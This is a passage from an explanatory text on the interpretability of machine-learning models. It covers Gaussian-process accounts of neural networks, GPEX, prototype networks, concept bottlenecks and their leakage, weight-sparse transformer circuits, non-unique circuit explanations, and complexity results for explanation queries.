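The tangent kernel gives a similar result about the order in which a network learns. If the kernel is constant and training minimises the squared error, the error on the training data splits into separate patterns that each shrink at their own rate. For the usual kernels, smooth patterns shrink fastest, so the network learns the broad shape of a function before its fine detail.

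Theory can also guide engineers. In networks that use a common S-shaped function instead of the ReLU, a low weight variance makes different inputs look more alike with every layer, while a high one makes similar inputs look unrelated. Earlier researchers had calculated the boundary between these regimes and found that deep networks are easiest to train near it. Lee and colleagues found that their GPs were also most accurate there.

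All of this describes a whole family of networks. It helps someone choose a depth or a weight variance, but it doesn't explain why the network rated a particular patient's scan as suspicious.

### Why finite networks depart from the limit

In a finite network the kernel can change, and *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives why. If the weights are Gaussian, each layer is a GP even at finite width, provided we fix a table of how similarly the units in the layer below respond to each pair of inputs. With N units, the entries in this table vary randomly from one network to another, with variance proportional to 1/N. A hundred times as many units makes the typical variation ten times smaller.

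At infinite width, the table of similarities between inputs, called the kernel, is fixed before any data arrive. Training can only change how the network combines its hidden units, which still respond as they did at the start. In a finite network, the table depends on the weights, so training can move towards weights that produce a table better suited to the task. For example, the network can learn to represent two photographs of horses similarly even if their pixels differ. This is called feature learning, and it does not happen in the GP limit. Other ways of scaling the weights do allow feature learning at infinite width, but then the network no longer reduces to a GP with a fixed kernel.

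Lee and colleagues saw no clear advantage for networks that could learn features, but they tested only fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. These did poorly on photographs. Akbarnejad, Bigras and Ray (2021), in *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an 18-layer ResNet that classified 95.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Only part of the gap between 56% and 95% can come from feature learning, because the ResNet also scans the image with small filters, a method people can also build into a GP's kernel. Still, a result about fully connected networks is weak evidence that feature learning doesn't matter.

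Feature learning also produces much of what researchers look for with concept probes and mechanistic methods. The argument from equivalence therefore covers only unusual networks, whose hidden layers have learned no features for researchers to find.

### Domingos's claim about trained networks

Pedro Domingos tried to extend the equivalence to finite networks after training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, starts from a single step of gradient descent. A step of size ε changes the output at x by approximately

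−ε × Σᵢ L′ᵢ × ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ)

The sum runs over the training examples. L′ᵢ is the rate at which the error on example i changes with the network's output for that example, and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. The product ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ) is large if the same parameter change would raise both outputs, so it measures how similarly the network treats x and xᵢ.

Adding up all the steps gives the final output as the initial output plus a contribution from each training example. Domingos calls the accumulated similarity the path kernel and writes the result as

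output(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

A deep network resembles a kernel machine, a model that predicts by comparing a new case with stored ones, as the mean of a GP does. Domingos concludes that the network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and that knowing this makes them much easier to interpret. He also doubts that deep networks discover new representations of the data.

However, aᵢ and b depend on x, as Domingos concedes in a remark after the proof, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine each training example has one coefficient for all predictions. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call this dependence hard to interpret and point out that only the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. A stronger objection is that practically any function can be written in this form if the coefficients may change with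 every new case, so we learn nothing about the network from the form alone.

The path kernel isn't readable either. Computing it requires the network's gradients at every step of training, so it can't replace the network in an explanation. Because those gradients change with the weights, the kernel may contain representations that the network has learned, which weakens Domingos's doubt about representations. His view fits best at infinite width, where the kernel stays constant.

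Later work has mostly repaired a different weakness, which is that Domingos's result is only approximate because it assumes infinitely small training steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact formula for classifiers trained with steps of ordinary size, and *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) covers learning rates that change during training. In the exact version, a classifier is a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step, so a classifier trained for 100,000 steps would have 100,000 kernel machines to read.

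The formula has helped in some cases. Courtois and colleagues report that the kernel made predictions understandable in simple, low-dimensional tasks, but found limits when they trained a network to recover a shape from its boundary. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) combined the exact kernel with GPs to calculate how a classifier's outputs vary together, which exposed known weaknesses in generalisation.

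### Fitting a GP to a trained network

GPEX more directly trains a Gaussian process (GP) to imitate an already trained network. Akbarnejad and colleagues justify this by calling GPs "highly interpretable", because a GP bases each prediction on how similar the new case is to the training cases.

The method uses a separate GP for each output of the network, such as its score for "horse". A second network turns every image into a list of 20 numbers, and the kernel for two images is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The GP stores all the training images and the original network's outputs for them. Training adjusts the second network until the GP's mean matches the original network's output, with more weight on images where the GP's uncertainty is low. Akbarnejad and colleagues fitted the GPs on blends of pairs of training images, because a GP would match the network on any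 image it already stores, even without training.

GPEX was tested on four image classifiers. The outputs of the GPs and the networks were almost perfectly correlated for three of them and less closely correlated for the fourth, whose dataset had only 2,000 photographs of dogs and wolves. The table gives the percentage of test images that the GPs and the networks each classified correctly.

| Images | Network | GPs |
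|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.43 | 92.26 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.56 | 99.41 |
| Colon tissue | 96.80 | 93.60 |
| Dogs and wolves | 80.50 | 78.75 |

On CIFAR-10 and on colon tissue, the GPs and the network must have disagreed on at least 3% of the test images. The disagreements mostly occurred when the network's top scores were close together or all near zero. People are especially likely to want an explanation in these borderline cases.

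To explain a classification, GPEX shows the ten training images that are most similar to the input according to the kernel. For a close-up of a horse's head, these were other horses' heads, and for a distant horse, they were other distant horses. An image of an aeroplane that the network had mistaken for a cat was closest to pictures of cats' faces. The network that classified dogs and wolves seemed to recognise dogs by collars, people, a red ball and colourful backgrounds. A pathologist on the team found that the similarities between tissue images sometimes matched the way pathologists recognise tissue and sometimes depended on other details, such as white gaps left by sample preparation.

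Akbarnejad and colleagues also tested whether the neighbours were useful. They took the cars and horses from CIFAR-10, gave 45% of the training images the wrong label and trained a classifier, which was only 64.8% accurate. They then repeatedly picked a misclassified test image, checked its nearest training image and corrected that image's label if it was wrong. Accuracy approached 90% after they checked about 4,000 images, compared with about 7,000 when they used another example-based method to order the images. This is good evidence that GPEX can help people clean a dataset.

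It is much weaker evidence that people understand the classifier. The second network, which defines similarity, is based on a ResNet-50, so the explanation of an 18-layer network relies on one with about 50 layers. Because of the way GPEX builds its kernel, the GP's mean also reduces to a weighted sum of the 20 numbers. The explanation is therefore a small linear model, but nobody knows what its inputs mean.

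Matching the network's outputs also leaves open which neighbours are the right ones, so a close match is compatible with different explanations of the same classification. Suppose one of the 20 numbers records an animal's pose and another the colour of the background. If we multiply the second by ten and divide its weight by ten, every prediction stays the same, but the nearest training images will mostly share a background instead of a pose. GPEX restricts the size of the numbers, which limits such rescaling but doesn't rule it out.

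People can still use the neighbours to form hypotheses and test them. If a red ball seems to make the network predict "dog", someone can edit the ball out of the photograph and run the network again. The result would be informative even if nobody understood the similarity measure, but the evidence would then come from the experiment, not from the GP's transparency.

### Simpler kernels for complicated models

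GPEX closely matches a neural network, but its kernel is one that people can't interpret. In *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022) instead used a mixture of ten waves, whose frequencies have a plain meaning. To learn how a family of networks behaves, they trained many networks of the same design, collected their predictions and fitted one GP to all of them.

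In one experiment, 20 networks learned sums of sine curves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Li and colleagues fitted a new kernel at several stages of training and found that its range of frequencies widened as training went on. This widening, which is visible in a plot of the kernel, agrees with the theory that networks learn smooth patterns first.

The match was less exact than GPEX's. Untrained ReLU networks produced functions with a sharp corner, and the fitted kernel reproduced their rise and fall but couldn't produce the corner. This error matters less because Li and colleagues were studying the general tendencies of a design rather than explaining individual predictions.

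A readable kernel can also clarify deep GPs, whose stacked layers are hard to interpret. *Interpretable Deep Gaussian Processes with Moments* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves one reason for this difficulty, which is that with the usual kernels, turning a hidden function upside down leaves the probability of the whole model unchanged. A hidden curve that rises with floor area therefore can't mean anything by itself, since the same curve flipped upside down would be equally probable.

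Lu and colleagues replace the whole stack with a single GP that has the same covariances. For two layers with squared-exponential kernels, the result is

k(x, x′) = s₂² / √(1 + 2(s₁²/ℓ₂²)(1 − exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ₁²))))

where s₁ and ℓ₁ belong to the first layer and s₂ and ℓ₂ to the second. If all four are 1, the correlation between distant inputs levels off at 0.58, while in an ordinary GP with this kernel it falls to zero. The formula thus shows directly that adding a layer links outputs at inputs that are far apart. But it describes a substitute for the deep GP. The original produces extreme values more often, and the two agree closely only when s₁ is small compared with ℓ₂.

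## Neural networks built to be readable

Fitting a Gaussian process to a network doesn't make the network easier to read. Other researchers restrict a network's design before training it, so that people can follow at least part of what it computes. Such designs matter most for photographs and text, where trees and linear models usually don't perform well enough.

### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for recognising birds. Cynthia Rudin, who advocates readable models, is a co-author of the paper.

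The network begins with ordinary convolutional layers, which divide a photograph into a grid of seven by seven patches and describe each patch with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype is another list of the same length. The network calculates the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 patches, takes the smallest, and converts it into a score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

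Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Each species' total is a weighted sum of these scores.

Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. Training first arranges the internal space so that every bird has a patch close to one of its own species' prototypes and no patch close to those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the numbers of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. This makes the prototype visible as part of a real picture, such as the wing of a particular woodpecker. Finally, training adjusts the weights in the sum and pushes those that link a prototype to other species towards zero.

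For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the network matched the bird's head to a prototype head with a score of 6.5 and its wing to a prototype wing with a score of 4.4. It multiplied scores like these by their weights and added them up to classify the bird correctly. The explanation is therefore part of the calculation, unlike a saliency map. Adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same convolutional network without them, and slightly improved it for two of the six networks Chen and colleagues tried. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but the combined model has up to 6,000 prototypes to inspect.

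The scores don't show why two patches match. A wing might match another wing because of its colour, its stripes or something people can't see. Although the model was designed to be interpretable, it needed a post-hoc method to explain these matches. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a way to measure which visual property a prototype responds to.

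### Whether similar patches look similar to people

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that people can understand a ProtoPNet only if it gives two patches a high similarity score when they look alike and only then. They tested both conditions on networks trained with the same bird photographs.

In one test, they chose an image of a correctly classified bird whose head matched a head prototype. They then added noise designed to move the match elsewhere, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a 255-point scale. People couldn't see the difference, and the network still classified the bird correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than before. This shows that the network can treat patches as similar when they don't look similar to people. The test is weaker evidence about everyday use, because this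 kind of noise rarely occurs unless someone designs it.

The other test was more realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species alone. They tested the trained networks on compressed and uncompressed photographs of the first 100 species. The two versions looked almost the same to people, but the similarity scores fell sharply for the uncompressed version, and accuracy fell too. The networks had evidently learned to recognise some species by traces of compression.

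Reading the additive model in the pneumonia project revealed the asthma pattern, but these explanations show a bird's head next to another bird's head. A reader would see a sensible comparison and have no reason to suspect the file format. A hospital that collects scans from several clinics could easily have the same problem. Hoffmann and colleagues still consider prototypes useful in general. They found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy.

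Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, went further and used cars instead of birds as the prototypes. They first trained ProtoViT, a newer prototype network based on a transformer (the kind of network behind language models), on the 200 bird species. They then searched a collection of car photographs for the patches whose internal numbers were closest to each prototype, replaced the prototypes with those patches, and trained the network a little more.

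The best of the three networks classified 87.2% of test birds correctly with bird prototypes and 85.7% with car prototypes. Switching to car prototypes lowered the second network's accuracy from 86.1% to 83.6% and the smallest network's from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one correct classification, the strongest evidence was the bird's eye's resemblance to a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4.

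Prototypes can work like landmarks. A sailor can work out a ship's position from its distances to several lighthouses, whatever the lighthouses look like. Similarly, a photograph's similarity to 2,000 fixed points can locate it in the network's internal space precisely enough to classify it, even if the pictures that belong to those points have nothing to do with birds. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the pictures explain the network's classifications.

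Ordinary bird prototypes can still be meaningful. Chen and colleagues found that the patches closest to an individual prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the head of an albatross or the yellow stripe on a warbler's wing. Prototypes whose neighbours came from a mixture of species usually showed background, and a program could remove them automatically. The pictures can therefore be used to correct a model. But Baniecki and Biecek warn of confirmation bias, since a person who sees two similar wings will readily assume that the network compared the same features they noticed.

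### Concept bottlenecks

Baniecki and Biecek consider another design safe from their substitution, because its training ties each internal quantity to a label that people supplied. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a network into two parts. If x is an X-ray of a knee, the model computes

severity = f(g(x))

The first part, g, is a large convolutional network that predicts ten named concepts, including bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The second part, f, is a much smaller network that uses only the ten concept scores to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The training data are expensive to collect because they must include the correct concepts for each X-ray.

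Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. *Independent* training fits f to the concepts that radiologists recorded. *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to the predictions of g. *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising

error in severity + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. They also trained models to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The table gives the typical error in severity (the root mean squared error) and the share of birds that each model misclassified.

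| Training | Error in severity | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting the concepts first did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On birds, predicting the concepts first reduced accuracy by at least 2.4 percentage points. The bottleneck models got about 3% of bird attributes wrong, while linear probes for the same attributes in an ordinary network got 9% wrong. If people know in advance which concepts they care about, training the network to predict them works better than searching for them later.

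A person can also correct the model. If a radiologist sees that g has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur, she can change that score, and f will recalculate the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The recorded values came mostly from a single radiologist, which suggests that one doctor working with the model could improve its predictions. But no doctor took part in the simulation, which always supplied the right value. The apartment experiments are a reason to test this benefit with people before relying on it.

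One result suggests that simpler parts don't always make a model easier to control. When Koh and colleagues replaced f with a single linear layer, which is easier to read, correcting concepts on the X-rays helped less, even though the two versions were about equally accurate before the corrections, and they could not explain why.

Concepts can also make a model rely less on irrelevant cues. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on images in which each bird species appeared against its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. The bottleneck probably did better because several species share an attribute such as a red wing, so the training images showed it against many backgrounds. This might not be true of other concepts.

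### Information that leaks through a concept

A correction works as intended only if a concept's score measures the concept it is named for. Most bottlenecks pass on a graded score, such as a probability of 0.80, instead of a yes or no. The second part of the network can use small differences between these scores to obtain information unrelated to the concept, a problem researchers call leakage.

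Suppose that severity depends on bone spurs and on the thickness of the cartilage, but that "bone spur" is the only concept in the bottleneck. Joint training lowers the error if g finds some way of passing the thickness on to f. It might arrive at this code:

| Knee | Score for "bone spur" | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No spur, thick cartilage | 0.05 | 0 |
| No spur, thin cartilage | 0.20 | 1 |
| Spur, thick cartilage | 0.95 | 2 |
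| Spur, thin cartilage | 0.80 | 3 |

If we count any score above 0.5 as a yes, the concept is right for all four knees, so its accuracy looks normal. A radiologist who sees a score of 0.80 will probably take it for slight doubt about the spur. If she correctly confirms the spur by raising the score to 1, f responds as it would to a knee with thick cartilage and lowers the predicted severity from 3 to about 2, making the prediction worse.

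Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model trained jointly on the X-rays with very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01). Replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones slightly *increased* the error in predicting severity. They attribute this to concept scores that matched the true concepts less well. Leakage could be one cause, but the experiment doesn't separate it from ordinary inaccuracy.

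The bird models show that more accurate concepts don't always make corrections more effective. Joint training predicted the attributes slightly more accurately than the other two methods, yet corrections helped most after independent training. This may be partly because the scores in the joint and sequential bird models had no fixed upper or lower limit, so the researchers had to choose a number to stand for "yes". They used a value near the top of the scores seen in training.

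Another weakness of the bird labels is that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labelled as having them, so a network could get "black wings" right by recognising a crow from its beak. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used post-hoc methods to find the parts of the input behind each concept, and reports that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Such methods can be wrong, as the tests of saliency maps showed, but we would expect this finding if networks often infer attributes indirectly.

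Independent training prevents f from learning a code like the one in the table, because f is trained only on the recorded concepts. Another remedy is to round every score to yes or no before f receives it. In the example, f could not then distinguish thick cartilage from thin, and its best predictions would be 0.5 without a spur and 2.5 with one. Every prediction would be wrong by half a grade, but the score would indicate only whether there is a spur.

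The underlying problem is that the list of concepts is incomplete. Koh and colleagues considered adding a separate channel for information the concepts leave out. This would make it clear that the model uses extra information, but the channel might also carry information about bone spurs. Correcting the spur score would then change only part of the information about spurs that the model uses.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual design as predicting each concept from a separate internal representation. A representation that can predict a bone spur may also contain much other information, and nothing in this design keeps that information from affecting the answer. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a 2024 version that represents the concepts with a joint Gaussian distribution, so they can be correlated. When the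 radiologist confirms that the joint space is narrow, such a model can also raise the probability of bone spurs, which leaves fewer scores to correct by hand.

### Language models with few connections

Nobody has a list of concepts that covers everything a language model does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the model's connections instead. Nearly all the weights in an ordinary transformer are nonzero, which makes it easy for the model to mix concepts across its units. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this mixing, whereas sparse autoencoders try to undo it after training.

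Researchers trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

To see whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and connections, called a circuit, that could still do it. The search switched off as many units as possible by fixing them at their average activation, while keeping the probability of the right answer at about 86%. Circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall accuracy on code. When the researchers instead switched off only the circuit, performance on the task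 collapsed, so the rest of the model couldn't easily take over.

One circuit closes strings. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one unit is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another unit in that layer is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
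3. At the end of the string, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier positions, uses the first unit to find the opening mark.
4. The head copies the value of the second unit from that position. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

The circuit is therefore decomposable and simulatable in Lipton's sense. However, some units in these circuits also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

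Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. In a simplified example with a threshold of 0.15, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 after ten symbols, while a simple list with one has an average of 0.1, so both predictions are right. But after 40 symbols, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, and the circuit wrongly predicts a single bracket.

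Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and the complete model did make it. Long lists also caused it in dense models of similar ability. The researchers also predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, which it did. These predictions are good evidence that the explanation is useful, because experts who understood the mechanism could predict errors on code they had not used to find it.

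The evidence covers very few circuits. Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple and studied each in detail for about a day. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

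Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

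So they also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with translators between their internal activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect in a second task. This shows that the translators can carry some concepts across, but the dense model may still compute its answers differently from the sparse one.

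*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It applies two complementary checks to the weights of sparse models trained on code and simple stories, and compares them with dense models. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in the dense models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. The result for the nonzero weights is the informative one, because if 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, nearly all of a model's weights count as interpretable for that reason alone.

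### Several explanations of one small network

More than one circuit may reproduce a model's answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate circuit. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, or 25 parameters if every unit has a constant. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

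A network can compute XOR in several ways. It can check that A or B is true and that they aren't both true. It can also check for A without B, check for B without A, and accept either. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ, so understanding how the network works includes knowing which method it uses.

Méloux and colleagues searched the network for circuits, meaning parts that compute XOR perfectly without the rest, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "A and B". An interpretation was valid if every unit's activation always agreed with its gate's output. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

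They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for units that might carry out the intermediate steps. To test a match, they gave those units the activations they have on a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. This is one of the strictest tests in mechanistic interpretability, yet 159 matches passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

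Larger networks had more explanations. When each hidden layer grew from two units to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for realistic tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so an interpretation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell when a network computed several logic functions at once, at least up to four. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. But those layers had only three units each, so this is limited evidence about wide networks.

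A person with a calculator could simulate the XOR network in a few minutes. Yet its 25 parameters don't determine which algorithm it uses, so a model can be fully simulatable and still have no single explanation at the level people find easiest to understand. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity was not enough to identify a single explanation.

The sparse language models may have less of this ambiguity because they have fewer connections to choose from. Switching off a circuit also showed that the model depended on it, but Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in their circuits would require stricter tests.

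Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that people may not need a unique explanation. If an explanation correctly predicts what a model will do and shows how to change it, a second explanation that does the same doesn't make the first less useful. Physicists work with two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The bracket circuit helped because it predicted errors on long lists, and a rival account that predicted the same errors would have been just as useful.

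This reply is convincing for an engineer who wants to find faults. It is less convincing for an auditor who wants to know whether a model works out an applicant's sex as an intermediate step, because two explanations with equally good predictions could imply opposite answers. More data can sometimes decide between them. Two explanations of a language model that agree on every example so far may predict different continuations of a new piece of code, and running the model would show which is wrong. No such test is possible for XOR once the explanations agree on all four of its possible inputs.

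## What simplicity measures and what an explanation needs

The models described so far can be ranked by simplicity in at least five ways, and the rankings differ. But the claim that simpler models are more transparent is stated as if simplicity were a single quantity.

### Five meanings of "simple"

When people call a model simple, they most often mean that it has *few parameters*. By this count, a Gaussian process (GP) with one length scale is as simple as the rent formula, since each has three parameters. But the count leaves out the training data, which the GP needs for every prediction.

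A model can also be simple because it uses *few features for each prediction*. A tree with 1,000 leaves may need only ten features for any one person, while a linear model uses every feature that has a nonzero weight. *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested a related, published measure of an explanation's simplicity. Simpler explanations came with somewhat lower model performance. They also occurred for cases that people found hard to label, and they did not necessarily match the reasons people would give.

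A third meaning of simplicity is a *short description*, but the length depends on the language used. For example, one English sentence can describe the rule that the output is 1 when an odd number of ten switches are on. A decision tree for this rule has to test all ten switches on every path, so it needs 1,024 leaves, and a linear model can't represent the rule even for two switches. If the tree's branches can rejoin, 19 questions in total are enough, because all that matters at each step is whether the number of switches found on so far is odd or even.

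*Smoothness* means that similar inputs get similar outputs, so people can guess the output for a new case from a nearby one. Linear models are smooth, and so are GPs with the usual kernels. The outputs of trees and rule lists jump, as those of Rudin's COMPAS list do when a man turns 21. Such a jump is very easy to describe, though it may be unreasonable.

Finally, a model may be *easy to train*. A computer can fit a linear model by least squares quickly, and the solution is normally unique. Finding the smallest accurate decision tree is NP-hard, although anyone can use the tree once it has been found.

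The table compares typical models on these five meanings and on Lipton's three levels of transparency, assuming that people know what the inputs mean.

| | Linear model | Decision tree | GAM | GP | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few parameters | One per feature | Grows with the leaves | Several per curve | Few, plus all the data | No |
| Few features per prediction | Only if sparse | Yes | Only if sparse | No | No |
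| Short description | If few features | If few leaves | One plot per feature | Kernel only | No |
| Smooth function | Yes | No | Depends on the curves | With the usual kernels | Varies |
| Easy training | Yes | Fast, but rarely the best tree | Fairly | For a fixed kernel and modest data | No |
| Simulatability | If few features | If paths are short | With the plots at hand | If few training cases | Only if tiny |
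| Decomposability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kernel settings only | Rarely |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | Partly | Partly | For a fixed kernel | No |

The deep network ranks last or nearly last in almost every row, so the familiar diagram of accuracy against interpretability places it correctly. The order of the other models depends on the measure. The tree is best on features per prediction but worst on smoothness. The GP is close to the linear model on algorithmic transparency but close to the network on simulatability.

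A model's simulatability depends mostly on how long its description is, and its algorithmic transparency depends on how easy it is to train. Smoothness doesn't correspond to any of Lipton's levels of transparency, though it helps people anticipate a model's behavior without calculating anything. Someone who asks for a "simple" model should therefore say what they want to do with it.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

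Another way to compare models is by the work it takes to answer questions about them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering the question falls into an easier complexity class. This means that the work grows more slowly as the models get larger.

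They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Take an invented lender that gives an applicant five points for a job, three for savings, two for a guarantor and one for having repaid an earlier loan, and approves anyone with at least six points. An applicant with everything except a guarantor has nine points and gets the loan. Barceló and colleagues would ask four questions, or queries, about her:

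- *Minimum change:* How few features would have to change to alter the decision? The answer is one, because without the job she would have only four points.
- *Minimum sufficient reason:* What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? Her job and savings are enough, since they give eight points.
- *Checking a sufficient reason:* Does a proposed set of features guarantee the decision? Her job alone doesn't, because it gives only five points.
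- *Counting completions:* If only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? If all we know is that she has a job, seven of the eight combinations do.

Anyone can list every case for four features, but 60 features have more than a billion billion combinations, so a computer needs a shortcut. The table shows the complexity of each query for linear models, for multilayer networks with ReLU units, and for decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches may rejoin.

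| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample that proves the answer is no, but proving a yes may take very long. The class Σ₂ᵖ is harder still. To find a network's smallest sufficient reason, for example, a computer has to search among candidates that are each hard to check. #P is a class of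 counting problems, which computer scientists believe are even harder. Nearly everyone in the field assumes these differences in difficulty are real, but none has been proven.

Linear models are easier to explain than decision diagrams for one of the queries and harder for another. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model by ranking the features by how strongly they support the decision, then taking them from the top until the decision is certain. This works because each feature's weight is fixed, so a job is worth five points whatever else is true of the applicant. In a decision tree, a feature's importance depends on the branch, so no such ranking exists, and the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary trees.

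A computer can easily count approvals for a tree by starting at the leaves and working up. At a question whose answer is unknown, the share of approvals is the average of the shares on the two branches. For a linear model, the computer has to count the combinations of points that reach the threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem about fitting items into a limited space.

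Networks are never easier than either of the other two models. Counting is in the same complexity class for networks and linear models, but for linear models a computer can always approximate the count efficiently, and it can count exactly in reasonable time if the weights are small whole numbers, like the lender's points. Neither is possible for networks under standard assumptions.

These classes can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. On a finer scale, Barceló and colleagues show that minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, if the weights have limited precision and an unproven assumption holds. That gap is too wide to help much in choosing between, say, six layers and eight.

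This is the best formal support for the usual ranking, but it concerns only how the work of answering queries grows with model size in the hardest cases of each class. A network with 13 parameters and two yes-or-no inputs has only four possible input combinations, so a computer can answer every query about it immediately. The result also concerns work done by a computer, which may quickly return a smallest sufficient reason with 300 features, too many for a person to take in. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they say the comparison depends on the choice of queries.

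A sufficient reason may be long because it has to hold without exception. Relaxing this requirement, for example by accepting a set of features that makes the decision 95% likely, can make a minimal reason harder to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports a 2022 proof of this by Arenas and colleagues for decision trees. A computer can quickly find a minimal reason that guarantees a tree's prediction, but finding one that only makes the prediction likely is NP-hard.

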